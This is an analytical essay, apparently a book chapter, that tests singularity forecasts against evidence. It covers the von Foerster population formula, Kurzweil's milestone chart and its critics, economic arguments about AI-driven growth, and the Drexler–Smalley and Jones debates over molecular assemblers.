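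The fifth row differs in kind from the others because Roco's generations classify products by what they do, whereas the singularity is a claim about the speed of progress in general. Kennedy explained the singularity by writing that the growth rate of any exponential curve sooner or later "becomes almost infinite". This is wrong, because the percentage rate of exponential growth never changes. After fifty years at 40 percent a year, a quantity is about 20 million times its original size, and in the next year it gains another 8 million times its original size. This looks like a vertical line on a graph, but the rate is still 40 percent and no date stands out from the rest. Only hyperbolic growth would fit Kennedy's description, and he gave no reason to think that technology was growing that way.

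Kennedy cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which puts the singularity in 2045, and wrote on his opening page that futurists were talking about a date around the middle of the century. The year 2020 seems to come from the layout of the list. Roco's fourth generation ended that year, so the next heading had to begin then.

His account of what believers assume is more accurate than his mathematics. They expect material demand and competition to keep driving technology forward, artificial intelligence to begin speeding up science by making discoveries too complex for people, and technology to solve most present problems, including scarcity, disease and pollution. The case for a singularity depends mainly on the second assumption. If machines do the research that produces better machines, progress could speed up a great deal, whereas the first assumption alone would give only more of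 the growth that people already knew.

Kennedy then gave the best objection to his own heading. He wrote that even if science advances rapidly, technology and daily life are likely to change "at a much slower pace", because companies need time to turn discoveries into products and because people and institutions resist change. After replacing their office typewriters, firms took more than a decade to reorganize their supply chains around the internet. Computers did not noticeably raise productivity until companies had changed how they worked. By this reasoning, most people's lives could stay much the same for years after a burst of machine-made discoveries. Brown and Duguid had made a similar argument against Joy, but Kennedy used it to adjust the timetable, which still included the singularity.

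Kennedy was less cautious about the dangers Joy feared. He thought most scientists had discredited the idea of runaway nanobots, partly because nobody could say where they would get their energy. He agreed that people would have to address engineered germs, but could not see how to avoid the risk entirely without giving up cures for cancer. On machines more intelligent than people, he thought Joy might well be right about where technology was heading, but was much less likely to be right about its "evil effects". He reasoned that the benefits of technology had historically vastly outweighed its dangers, and that society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them.

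That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's earlier description of the singularity, after which human society would be "incomparably different from what it is today". The good record of steam engines and antibiotics is weak evidence about a future that different from the past, and if the record is a reliable guide, there is little reason to expect a singularity. Kennedy could have held either view, but he assumed a break with the past when describing the promise of technology and relied on the past record when dismissing the risk.

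He also reported that policymakers had "relatively little serious debate" about long-term threats to human existence, a little more than three years after Congress had put superhuman artificial intelligence on its list of concerns. They mostly discussed the health effects of nanoparticles and how much say the public should have. Kennedy's own proposals dealt with the same matters. He wanted clear labels on products that contain nanomaterials, and a rule requiring companies to give their safety test results to the Food and Drug Administration. He opposed a call by the environmental group Friends of the Earth for a moratorium on such products. He complained that the group had cited the British academies at least fourteen times without mentioning their finding that a moratorium was not justified.

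These proposals rested on a belief that society corrects its mistakes. Kennedy argued that any technology that does serious harm quickly attracts attention, so people can remove a harmful product relatively soon. He also argued that a political process could not guide the future any better than the market. Even an ordinary material like asbestos is a hard case for him, because the diseases it causes can take decades to appear, and by then builders had put it in millions of homes. A government could still ban asbestos and pay to have it removed, but nobody could recall an engineered germ that had already spread around the world. Vinge's prisoner, thinking a million times faster than the jailers, would act before they finished a cost-benefit analysis.

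## 1960 to 2026: testing the curve that points to a singularity

In November 1960, *Science* published a formula in which world population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had fitted it to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Kurzweil's chart of milestones in biology and technology follows almost the same kind of curve, which becomes infinite at a date two or three years away.

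### The population formula

Demographers often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception. People can communicate, so they can act together against nature almost like a single player in a game. A larger population might do this better, and so grow faster. The constants that best fitted the 24 estimates gave

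N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *t* is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population, as in the simplest case of hyperbolic growth. At the start of 1960 there were 66.87 years to go. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and the formula gives 2.79 billion people. At the start of 2020 there were 6.87 years to go, and the result is 26.6 billion.

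| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The formula was about 7 percent too low in 1960, which was also its typical error for earlier dates. The population stayed ahead of the formula for decades afterwards. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, although with the constants above, the formula and the population are about level that year.

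The population was ahead of the formula because it had grown unusually fast in the 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year, when the formula gave about 1.6 percent. The actual growth rate then fell while the formula's kept rising, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. The total population took another two decades to fall below the formula's, which explains why sources disagree about when the formula failed. Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the break to the early 1970s, while *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the formula with later data, puts it around 2000.

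The formula depends on a loop in which more people produce better technology, better technology raises living standards, and higher living standards make the population grow faster. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep up for at least three more generations, so that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death." So far they have been right about food, but higher living standards stopped speeding up population growth. As people became healthier, richer and better educated, they had fewer children, and the average fell from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources, but growth slowed while food per person was rising, so shortage can't be the main reason.

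The 1960 paper allowed for a fall in births. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level, and it mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Some governments pressured people to have fewer children, and China did so heavily, but births also fell in countries that applied no pressure.

To show how reliable the formula was, the paper calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have used it to predict the date. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The researchers of 1960, who were much closer to the date, put their own margin of error at about ten years. This record is impressive only if the loop holds, and the loop broke within about fifteen years of publication. Even without a fall in births, the formula would have failed well before 2026. It requires the population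 to grow by 14 percent a year in 2020 and to more than double in 2026, which is biologically impossible for humans.

### How to get a straight line out of history

Kurzweil's chart extends from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each factor of ten takes up the same distance. Agriculture, for example, began 11,000 years ago, and the next milestone, which combines the wheel, writing and the first large civilizations, came 4,907 years ago. Agriculture is therefore plotted at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,093 on the vertical axis. The milestones lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present, which Kurzweil offered as support for his law of accelerating returns.

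Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had compiled the data, explained how weak they were in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book. He had started with lists of major events from sources such as Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied another list without dates, which Modis added. One more list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he said that the other lists had heavily influenced both of these. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of those he already had, and presented all fifteen as independent.

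Boyer's list also continued into the future. In his next two milestones, human activities devastate species and the environment, and humans disappear. Kurzweil used Boyer's past events to support a forecast of merging with machines, so people can evidently accept the same history and predict different next steps.

Combining the lists required deciding what counts as one event. Modis's milestone at 430 million years ago groups the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, with the first trees and the first reptiles, although these events are spread over about 200 million years. Another milestone, 50 years before 2000, includes the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik. Dividing the Cambrian period as finely as Modis divided the twentieth century would produce several milestones there, with much shorter gaps between them.

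Even an honest list of events can produce a straight line without any acceleration. Suppose a historian knows recent times in more detail than distant ones, and lists events from 10,000, 3,000, 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 7,000, 2,000, 700, 200, 70 and 20 years. On Kurzweil's axes these points fall almost exactly on a straight line, but only because the historian knows less about earlier periods. The choice of axes also contributes to the pattern. Since the next event is also in the past, the gap after an event is always shorter than the time from that event to the present, so every point lies below a diagonal line.

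Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. That is true if the line comes from how people remember the past. If milestones really did speed up toward a fixed date in the twenty-first century, the gaps between the latest milestones on Franklin's chart would have stopped shrinking at about a century. Lists of great events from old encyclopedias could therefore help to distinguish the two explanations.

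Technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, and that is clear without the chart. The chart would have to support the stronger claim that one law has governed the pace of change since before life began, but the choice of which events to plot could produce the same line without any such law.

### Drum extends the line

In September 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, noticed that one version of the chart stopped about thirty years earlier. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that inventions as important as agriculture or the computer should by then be arriving about a week apart. Drum asked why the singularity was not already imminent.

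Kurzweil replied by email that one can't extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes into the future, because the chart's time axis approaches the present but never reaches it. The line, he wrote, showed only that change had accelerated in the past. In his view, a forecast should use an ordinary time axis, on which exponential growth reaches "fantastic levels eventually."

Drum was right on this point, however. He had filled in the thirty years between the last milestone and 2005, which the axis covers, and had not extended the line into the future. If the line describes a law, it should hold for those years, and if it doesn't, it is poor evidence for one.

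Kurzweil was right that the zero on the time axis matters. A chart that measures time back from 2005 makes the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing in 2005, whatever history was like. If the gaps are instead about half the time remaining until 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, milestones in 2005 should have been about twenty years apart. Drum's interval of a week therefore results from where Kurzweil put the zero, and a better test would estimate the date from the data.

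### Korotayev finds the hyperbola

Korotayev carried out that test in 2018, using a method that the physicist Alexander Panov had developed. He replaced the time to the next milestone with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and looked for the date that gave the best fit to Modis's 27 milestones. The result was

y = 2.054 / x^1.003

where *y* is the number of milestones per year and *x* is the number of years left until 2029. The exponent is so close to 1 that he dropped it. In 1829, with 200 years to go, the formula gives about one milestone per century. Two thousand years before the end, it gives about one per millennium.

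This is a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fits the same data badly. Korotayev was astonished that Kurzweil had missed this, since a few pages after the chart Kurzweil prints a graph of a hyperbola to explain mathematical singularities. The finding also undermines the reply to Drum, because on the ordinary time axis that Kurzweil recommended, the milestones do not follow the exponential trend he described.

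R², a measure of how much of the variation a formula accounts for, was 0.9989, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the milestones range so widely, from ten billion years ago to five years ago, that almost any list with steadily shrinking gaps would have a high R². Even if every gap missed the curve by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.98. Modis had made a similar complaint about the R² values on Kurzweil's graphs.

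The date is much less secure than the fit. A milestone from a million years ago looks the same whether the end comes in 2029 or 2129, so only the most recent gaps can settle the matter. Using Korotayev's constant, each of them implies its own date:

| Gap between milestones | Length in years | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 125 | 2032 |
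| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the internet | 45 | 2042 |

These dates differ by a century. Someone who counted the atomic bomb in 1945 and Sputnik in 1957 as separate milestones would calculate a date of 1970 from the 12-year gap between them.

Korotayev's better evidence comes from a list of about twenty events that Panov compiled in Moscow, using no sources in common with Modis, who worked in Geneva. Many of Panov's events differ from Modis's, yet the best-fitting curve is nearly identical, with an exponent of 1.01 and a date of 2027. The formula of von Foerster and his colleagues has an exponent of 0.99 and also points to 2027. Korotayev objected to how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones, but he found three such similar results hard to dismiss.

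Although Modis and Panov used separate sources, they could still share a bias because both looked back from about the year 2000. If people remember recent events better than older ones, both lists would lead to a date soon after they were written. The population figures are more independent because they count people. Population growth is plausibly linked to the human part of the lists, since more people can make more inventions, but this can't explain why the first mammals and the first flowering plants should lie on the same curve.

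Korotayev interpreted 2029 as an inflection, the point at which a long acceleration gives way to a slowdown, rather than as an explosion. His precedent was population, whose hyperbolic growth ended about fifty years before the date at which the formula becomes infinite. He believed that technological and economic growth had begun to slow at about the same time. Panov, whose own calculation had put the singularity in 2004, soon turned to studying the slowdown of science. Population growth did follow this pattern, but it is a single case, and it slowed because people had fewer children, which is no reason to expect invention to slow on its own.

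### Modis's S-curve

Modis also expected a slowdown, and he based it on a general rule. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left, and this produces the S-shaped logistic curve

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where *M* is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By the time it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent too high, which Modis thought most people would notice. If a trend still looks exponential but has begun to have serious effects on society, he reasoned, it probably has something like a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase left, which is far too little for a singularity.

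In reply to Kurzweil's staircase of S-curves, Modis argued that the small curves lie within a larger one, which also levels off. He is surely right that growth in a finite world has to stop somewhere, but his own examples show how hard it is to find the ceiling in advance. He judged that the population explosion began at 28 percent of the ceiling if dated from 1950, but at 8 percent if dated from the seventeenth century.

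Several of his ceilings have already proved too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by less than a factor of eight before it levelled off. The largest chips then had a few billion, and the largest processors today have more than a hundred billion. He thought internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72 percent of the population, but it is now well above 90 percent. He also found that an S-curve fitted US economic output about three times better than an exponential did, and concluded that growth would gradually slow from 2013 onward. Instead, it averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, a little faster than in the decade before.

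Modis did better with the milestones, at least by his own count. Twenty years after his first article, he noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But he had no rule for what counts as a milestone, and someone else might have counted the smartphone in 2007 or ChatGPT in 2022. Because Modis himself decided whether a milestone had occurred, this was not a very strict test of his forecast.

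### From more computing to more growth

Better computers could restore the feedback loop that broke in the population formula. Rich people don't have more children, but they buy more machines, and if machines can invent things, wealth would again produce more inventors. Whether this speeds up the whole economy depends on what people do with computing as it gets cheaper, a question the Australian economist John Quiggin raised in a review of Kurzweil's book.

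In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) noted that some parts of life had changed enormously while others had hardly changed. The book he was reviewing had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, but anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

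He assumed, following Moore's law, that computers would improve a thousandfold in twenty years. If people mostly kept doing the same things with them, computing would become almost free and add less and less to economic growth. But if digital methods took over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, a growing part of the economy would improve as fast as computers did. This had already happened in communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades. Around 1990, progress jumped to about 70 percent a year for anything that could be sent as digital data.

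Quiggin expressed the difference through the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which people use more of it when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls by a factor of *p* and the elasticity is ε, total spending on computing changes by a factor of

p^(ε − 1)

With a thousandfold fall in price and an elasticity of 1.2, spending rises fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.8, it falls to a quarter of its original level. It stays the same only if the elasticity is exactly 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. An activity's share of the economy determines how much its growth adds to overall growth. An activity that makes up 5 percent of the economy and grows by 40 percent a year adds about 2 percentage points. If it made up half the economy, it would add about 20.

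Elasticity is likely to be low where computing is only one of several things a job needs. If a house takes a thousand hours of planning and a thousand hours of building, computers that did all the planning instantly would save only half the work, and better computers would save no more. Quiggin also suggested that some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement. He wrongly called these problems "polynomial" and admitted the mistake when a reader pointed it out, but it doesn't affect the idea.

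In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out that computing could spread through the economy and produce unprecedented growth, and he thought even a small chance of this was worth planning for. That position was more careful than the title he gave the review when he republished it in October 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed*. The new subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The comparison fits 2026 poorly, because AI now solves mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. His economic argument holds up better because it did not depend on AI remaining weak.

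The growth figures so far do not show an explosion. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, US growth followed its usual trend from 2002 to 2024. It exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. The economist Liang (2026) notes in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who Would Like to Experience Mass Unemployment?") that China's economy grew by 5.2 percent in 2023 and 5.0 percent in each of the next two years. In late November 2026, Wolfers wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that he was still waiting for AI's productivity boom.

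AI already has a large effect on growth in the United States, but much of it comes from construction. *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports a forecast that AI will account for more than half of the country's net domestic investment by 2028. Building a data center raises output even if no one later makes good use of the computers, so that spending is not evidence that machines have made the rest of the economy more productive.

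Forecasts for the next few years cover almost the whole range between Quiggin's two cases. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, models three scenarios for the United States. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economy would double every five years at that rate, which is extraordinarily fast but still far from infinite growth.

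Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and regard 4 or 5 percent as more reasonable, which would still be about twice the recent American rate. Their view is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's single curve, on which technical ability and its effects on the world rise together.

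Quiggin returned to the subject on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), where he asked whether AI use was growing fast enough to pay for the data centers. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and tokens have become far cheaper while people use many more of them. He thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money invested in data centers would be lost. He linked to a chart on which spending on tokens had flattened. If spending is flat while prices fall, however, the elasticity is close to 1, which is the knife-edge between his two cases.

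## 2001 to 2010: objections from nanoscientists and philosophers

A curve of past progress cannot show whether a particular machine will work. Kurzweil's timetable depended on robots the size of blood cells by about 2030. Between 2001 and 2010, a chemist and a physicist explained why they did not expect anyone to build such robots the way Eric Drexler proposed. In the same years, several philosophers asked whether people should debate the ethics of these machines at all when ordinary technology was already causing problems.

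### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley of Rice University had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. He considered an assembler almost useless if it could not replicate. Even placing a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of carbon, which contains 6 × 10^23 atoms. He considered a self-replicating assembler frightening. If an assembler of a billion atoms copied itself first, and every copy did the same, there would be about 10^18 of them after a minute, and together they could make the 12 grams in less than a thousandth of a second.

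Smalley argued that neither kind was possible. An atom's bonds with its neighbors depend on the exact position of every atom nearby, so to put one atom in place, an assembler would have to control all the others around it, with an arm for each. The arms are also made of atoms, so they would not fit in a site only about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom bonds to the arm carrying it and often can't be released in the right spot.

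Drexler replied later that year in a paper with Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two molecules, so a surface can hold one still while a single arm brings the other. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment by Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee, who used a scanning tunneling microscope, an instrument with a needle that ends in a single atom. Ho and Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with the needle, carried it to an iron atom on a silver surface and bonded the two. This took only one "finger", the needle, and the molecule did not stay stuck to it. Drexler's group also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell and has neither problem.

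Ho and Lee's experiment refutes the claim that a finger can never place and release anything, but it doesn't show that a machine could do so a billion times without supervision. They worked in a vacuum at about 13 degrees above absolute zero, chose each move themselves, and used two substances that bond readily.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* attributes Smalley's article to the public fear of gray goo that followed Bill Joy's essay. That fear may explain the article's timing, but the objection is older. In the 1997 Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an interviewee names fat fingers and sticky fingers as the two obstacles to a universal assembler.

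### The letters of 2003

Drexler pressed Smalley for an answer in open letters. Their last exchange appeared in Chemical & Engineering News that December as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. He wrote that his own assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors and need no fingers to hold them.

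Smalley used the comparison to pose a dilemma. He agreed that a robot using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work in water, where chemistry cannot make steel, copper, aluminum or a crystal of silicon. A robot that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no water. In a flask, molecules collide at random and from every direction, so a chemist has to rely on one part of a molecule being more reactive than the rest. In Drexler's factory, conveyors and arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling which molecules met, and at what angle. He expected a million steps a second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

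Chemical synthesis is far less reliable than a replicator would need to be. A machine that makes DNA one unit at a time gets each step right about 99.5 percent of the time, so after 200 steps only 37 percent of the strands are complete. A replicator that placed a billion atoms one at a time would need an error rate below one in 1.4 billion to produce a perfect copy half the time. Drexler planned for spare parts to cover some failures, which would relax this requirement, but his figures came from calculations, and no experiment had come close to them.

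In his last letter Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but not the one the engineer wants. He had seen no convincing argument that Drexler could rely on more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. He also repeated that any tool precise enough would need a liquid around it. The claim about liquid was weaker. Drexler pointed out afterwards, in KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), that many enzymes work without water, as chemists had known since 1984. Six months later, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusion but none who would endorse the argument about water.

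The objection that the list was short was much better, because only laboratory work could show how long it was. In 2006, a National Academies panel asked for experiments for much the same reason.

Each man also thought the other was endangering the field, though neither's concern bears on whether an assembler can work. Smalley had read thirty essays by Texas schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler. Drexler thought that calming people with false claims of impossibility would eventually fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to a backlash.

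### Machines in warm water

Richard Jones, a British physicist who studies soft materials such as polymers, thought Drexler's machines broke no physical law but were badly suited to the human body, where Kurzweil wanted to use them. He argued this in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) and in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008). He wrote that a picture of a tiny submarine in a vein looks absurd to a physicist because it depends on engineering for large objects still working when everything is a million times smaller.

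Water, for instance, behaves like molasses at that size. The Reynolds number compares an object's inertia with the drag on it:

Re = ρvL/μ

where ρ is the density of the fluid, μ its viscosity, *v* the object's speed and *L* its length. For a submarine 100 metres long moving at 10 metres a second, the number is about a billion. For a bacterium one micrometre long swimming at 30 micrometres a second, it is about 0.00003. A submarine with its engines off glides a long way, whereas a bacterium that stops swimming halts within less than the width of an atom.

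Water molecules also bombard small objects constantly, which produces the jitter called Brownian motion. A ball 100 nanometres wide in water at body temperature wanders about 6 micrometres in a second, or sixty times its own width. Parts inside a machine shake too. If a part has stiffness *s*, its typical displacement is

x = √(kT/s)

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Drexler's technical designs include an arm with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre. At room temperature it would tremble by about 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the distance between two carbon atoms in diamond. Myosin, the protein that drives muscles, is roughly ten thousand times softer and swings by more than a nanometre. This is why Drexler wanted diamond. Myosin works anyway because it uses the shaking, catching movements that happen to go the right way.

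Finally, surfaces stick to each other at the nanoscale, and proteins stick to almost everything. Jones asked what would stop proteins from coating a nanobot and clogging its gears. Cells instead rely on parts that drift and collide, stick together where their shapes match, and work by changing shape. Jones concluded that useful medical devices would have to work the same way and would be "more bio than bot".

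Jones's 2008 article appeared in a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The report's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, is scathing about Kurzweil's hope that people now alive will live indefinitely, but the reason it gives is "Because we all know it's wrong." Its better point is that the breakthroughs are always predicted to arrive just in time to save the people predicting them. This is a good reason to check a forecast carefully, but the forecast could still be right. The magazine also overstated Jones's case. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out that the contents page claimed tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics", which Jones had never said.

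### Freitas and Merkle reply

Freitas and Merkle answered Jones in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), a letter of nine short points. They called his objections "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied point by point in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* (2009).

| Problem | Freitas and Merkle | Jones |
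|---|---|---|
| Proteins stick to the robot | Coatings can prevent this | The coatings work well in the laboratory, but the body still removes coated particles fairly quickly |
| Particles jam the gears | Sealed housings will protect them | The robot must let some molecules through, and no convincing design for the opening exists |
| Heat shakes the parts | Diamond motors, unlike those in cells, don't depend on the shaking | They would still have to withstand it |
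| Small diamonds turn to graphite | Most don't if other atoms cap the surface | Simulated diamonds 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres wide did rearrange their surfaces |
| Moving parts rub | Surfaces whose atoms don't line up slide almost freely | Parts this small may be too floppy for that, and nobody has simulated them properly |

Freitas and Merkle answer the objection about graphite best. A commenter in the forum discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* gives the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond capped with hydrogen, which melts at 270 °C and recrystallizes undamaged. But the building tips must stay uncapped to react, so the problem remains for the tips.

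Jones's strongest argument concerns the sealed housing. Freitas and Merkle argued that many products are made in cleaner places than those where people use them. Jones agreed and gave the example of a computer chip, which works in a dusty office because its maker can seal it completely and send only electrical signals in and out. But a medical robot has to take in fuel and sample the blood, and something else might block any opening that lets in a sugar molecule.

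Jones was less convincing about machines that stay in the factory. He had written that if rigid nanomachines worked only in a cold vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". One reader of Jones's *Coming soon (or not)* (2008) replied that such machines could still make solar cells, which would then work anywhere. Jones answered that extreme vacuum and liquid helium are very expensive, and that cheaper liquid nitrogen only halves the shaking. This is consistent with the formula above, in which displacement falls with the square root of the temperature. But chipmakers already do much of their work in costly vacuum chambers, and chip sales cover the expense. Such a factory could matter a great deal, and could make weapons, even if it couldn't produce the bloodstream robots Kurzweil envisioned. Its machines would also fail as soon as they left the vacuum, so they couldn't escape.

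Freitas and Merkle's ninth point was that nobody had yet done intense research on diamond machinery. Jones thought this odd, since a nanotechnology company had employed both as research scientists. He also mentioned more than 1,300 papers that cited the first experiment in moving single atoms. But he admitted that "none of my objections amounts to a proof of physical impossibility".

Jones also objected to how Kurzweil used evidence. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that nanobots will produce fully convincing virtual reality by 2030, partly on the grounds that electronic devices could already exchange signals with neurons without touching them. Jones looked up the two papers it cited. In one, the neurons had to grow on top of the transistors, in a flat layer in a dish. In the other, researchers had attached tiny crystals to the surface of neurons and suggested that later devices *could*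 control the cells.

Even if Jones's objections were all correct, they did not refute Vernor Vinge's version of the singularity, which did not depend on Drexler's machines. In the discussion under *Coming soon (or not)*, Jones acknowledged that such a version was possible and that he might have different arguments against it.

### Two lessons from the same cell

Drexler and Jones both argued from biology. Drexler took cells as proof that molecular machines can exist, follow instructions and copy themselves. He reasoned that if evolution produced such machines from proteins and fats by trial and error, engineers with diamond and computers ought to do far better. Jones treated cells as examples of good engineering at that size. Since evolution has had billions of years to adapt life to sticky surfaces and constant shaking, he argued, engineers should hesitate before using rigid parts where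 cells do without them.

The ribosome supports Drexler's case less than he wanted. It joins amino acids in a programmed order, in water, with an error every few thousand steps, which doesn't show that anything can build diamond in a vacuum with an error every billion steps.

Jones's inference also has a gap. Commenters on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* pointed out that evolution can reach only designs that it can approach by small steps, each of which works well enough to survive. The absence of jet engines and radios in animals is not evidence against either technology. Cells may lack diamond gears because such gears work badly in water or because no series of living intermediates leads to them, and only an experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

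Jones used the same inference to dismiss gray goo. In 2004 he wrote that people should stop worrying about it because it would be very hard to make nanoscale organisms better optimized than natural ones. This directly answers Drexler's comparison with an invading species, and it is a fairly strong argument against rigid robots that must operate in mud. But invaders such as the seaweed in the Mediterranean can succeed largely because nothing eats them, whether or not they are better designed. Jones granted that nobody knows how close life is to the best possible design, or how many alternatives disappeared by accident.

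### What people can build atom by atom in 2026

Smalley's list has grown since 2003 but is still short. In 2008 researchers in Japan used a microscope tip to swap single silicon and tin atoms on a surface at room temperature, spelling out "Si". Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, received public money to test Freitas and Merkle's proposals, and by 2011 his group could flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by mechanical force alone. In 2025 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, which has worked with Freitas and Merkle, described specially designed molecules that repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off a silicon probe. Removing a hydrogen atom to leave a reactive spot is an early step in Drexler's kind of chemistry, but nobody has gone on to build a diamond gear.

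The most advanced working devices combine both approaches, using a machine to set where atoms go and ordinary chemistry to attach them. In 2025 a team in Sydney reported a quantum processor built around phosphorus atoms in silicon. To make such a device, researchers use a microscope tip to knock selected hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, then let in a gas containing phosphorus, which sticks only in the gaps.

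These methods are also extremely slow. Jones estimated that a human cell contains about 10^14 atoms. A microscope placing one atom per second would need about three million years to build one cell, and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells. Drexler's answer was always to have vast numbers of arms working at once, but that requires machines that build machines, which do not exist.

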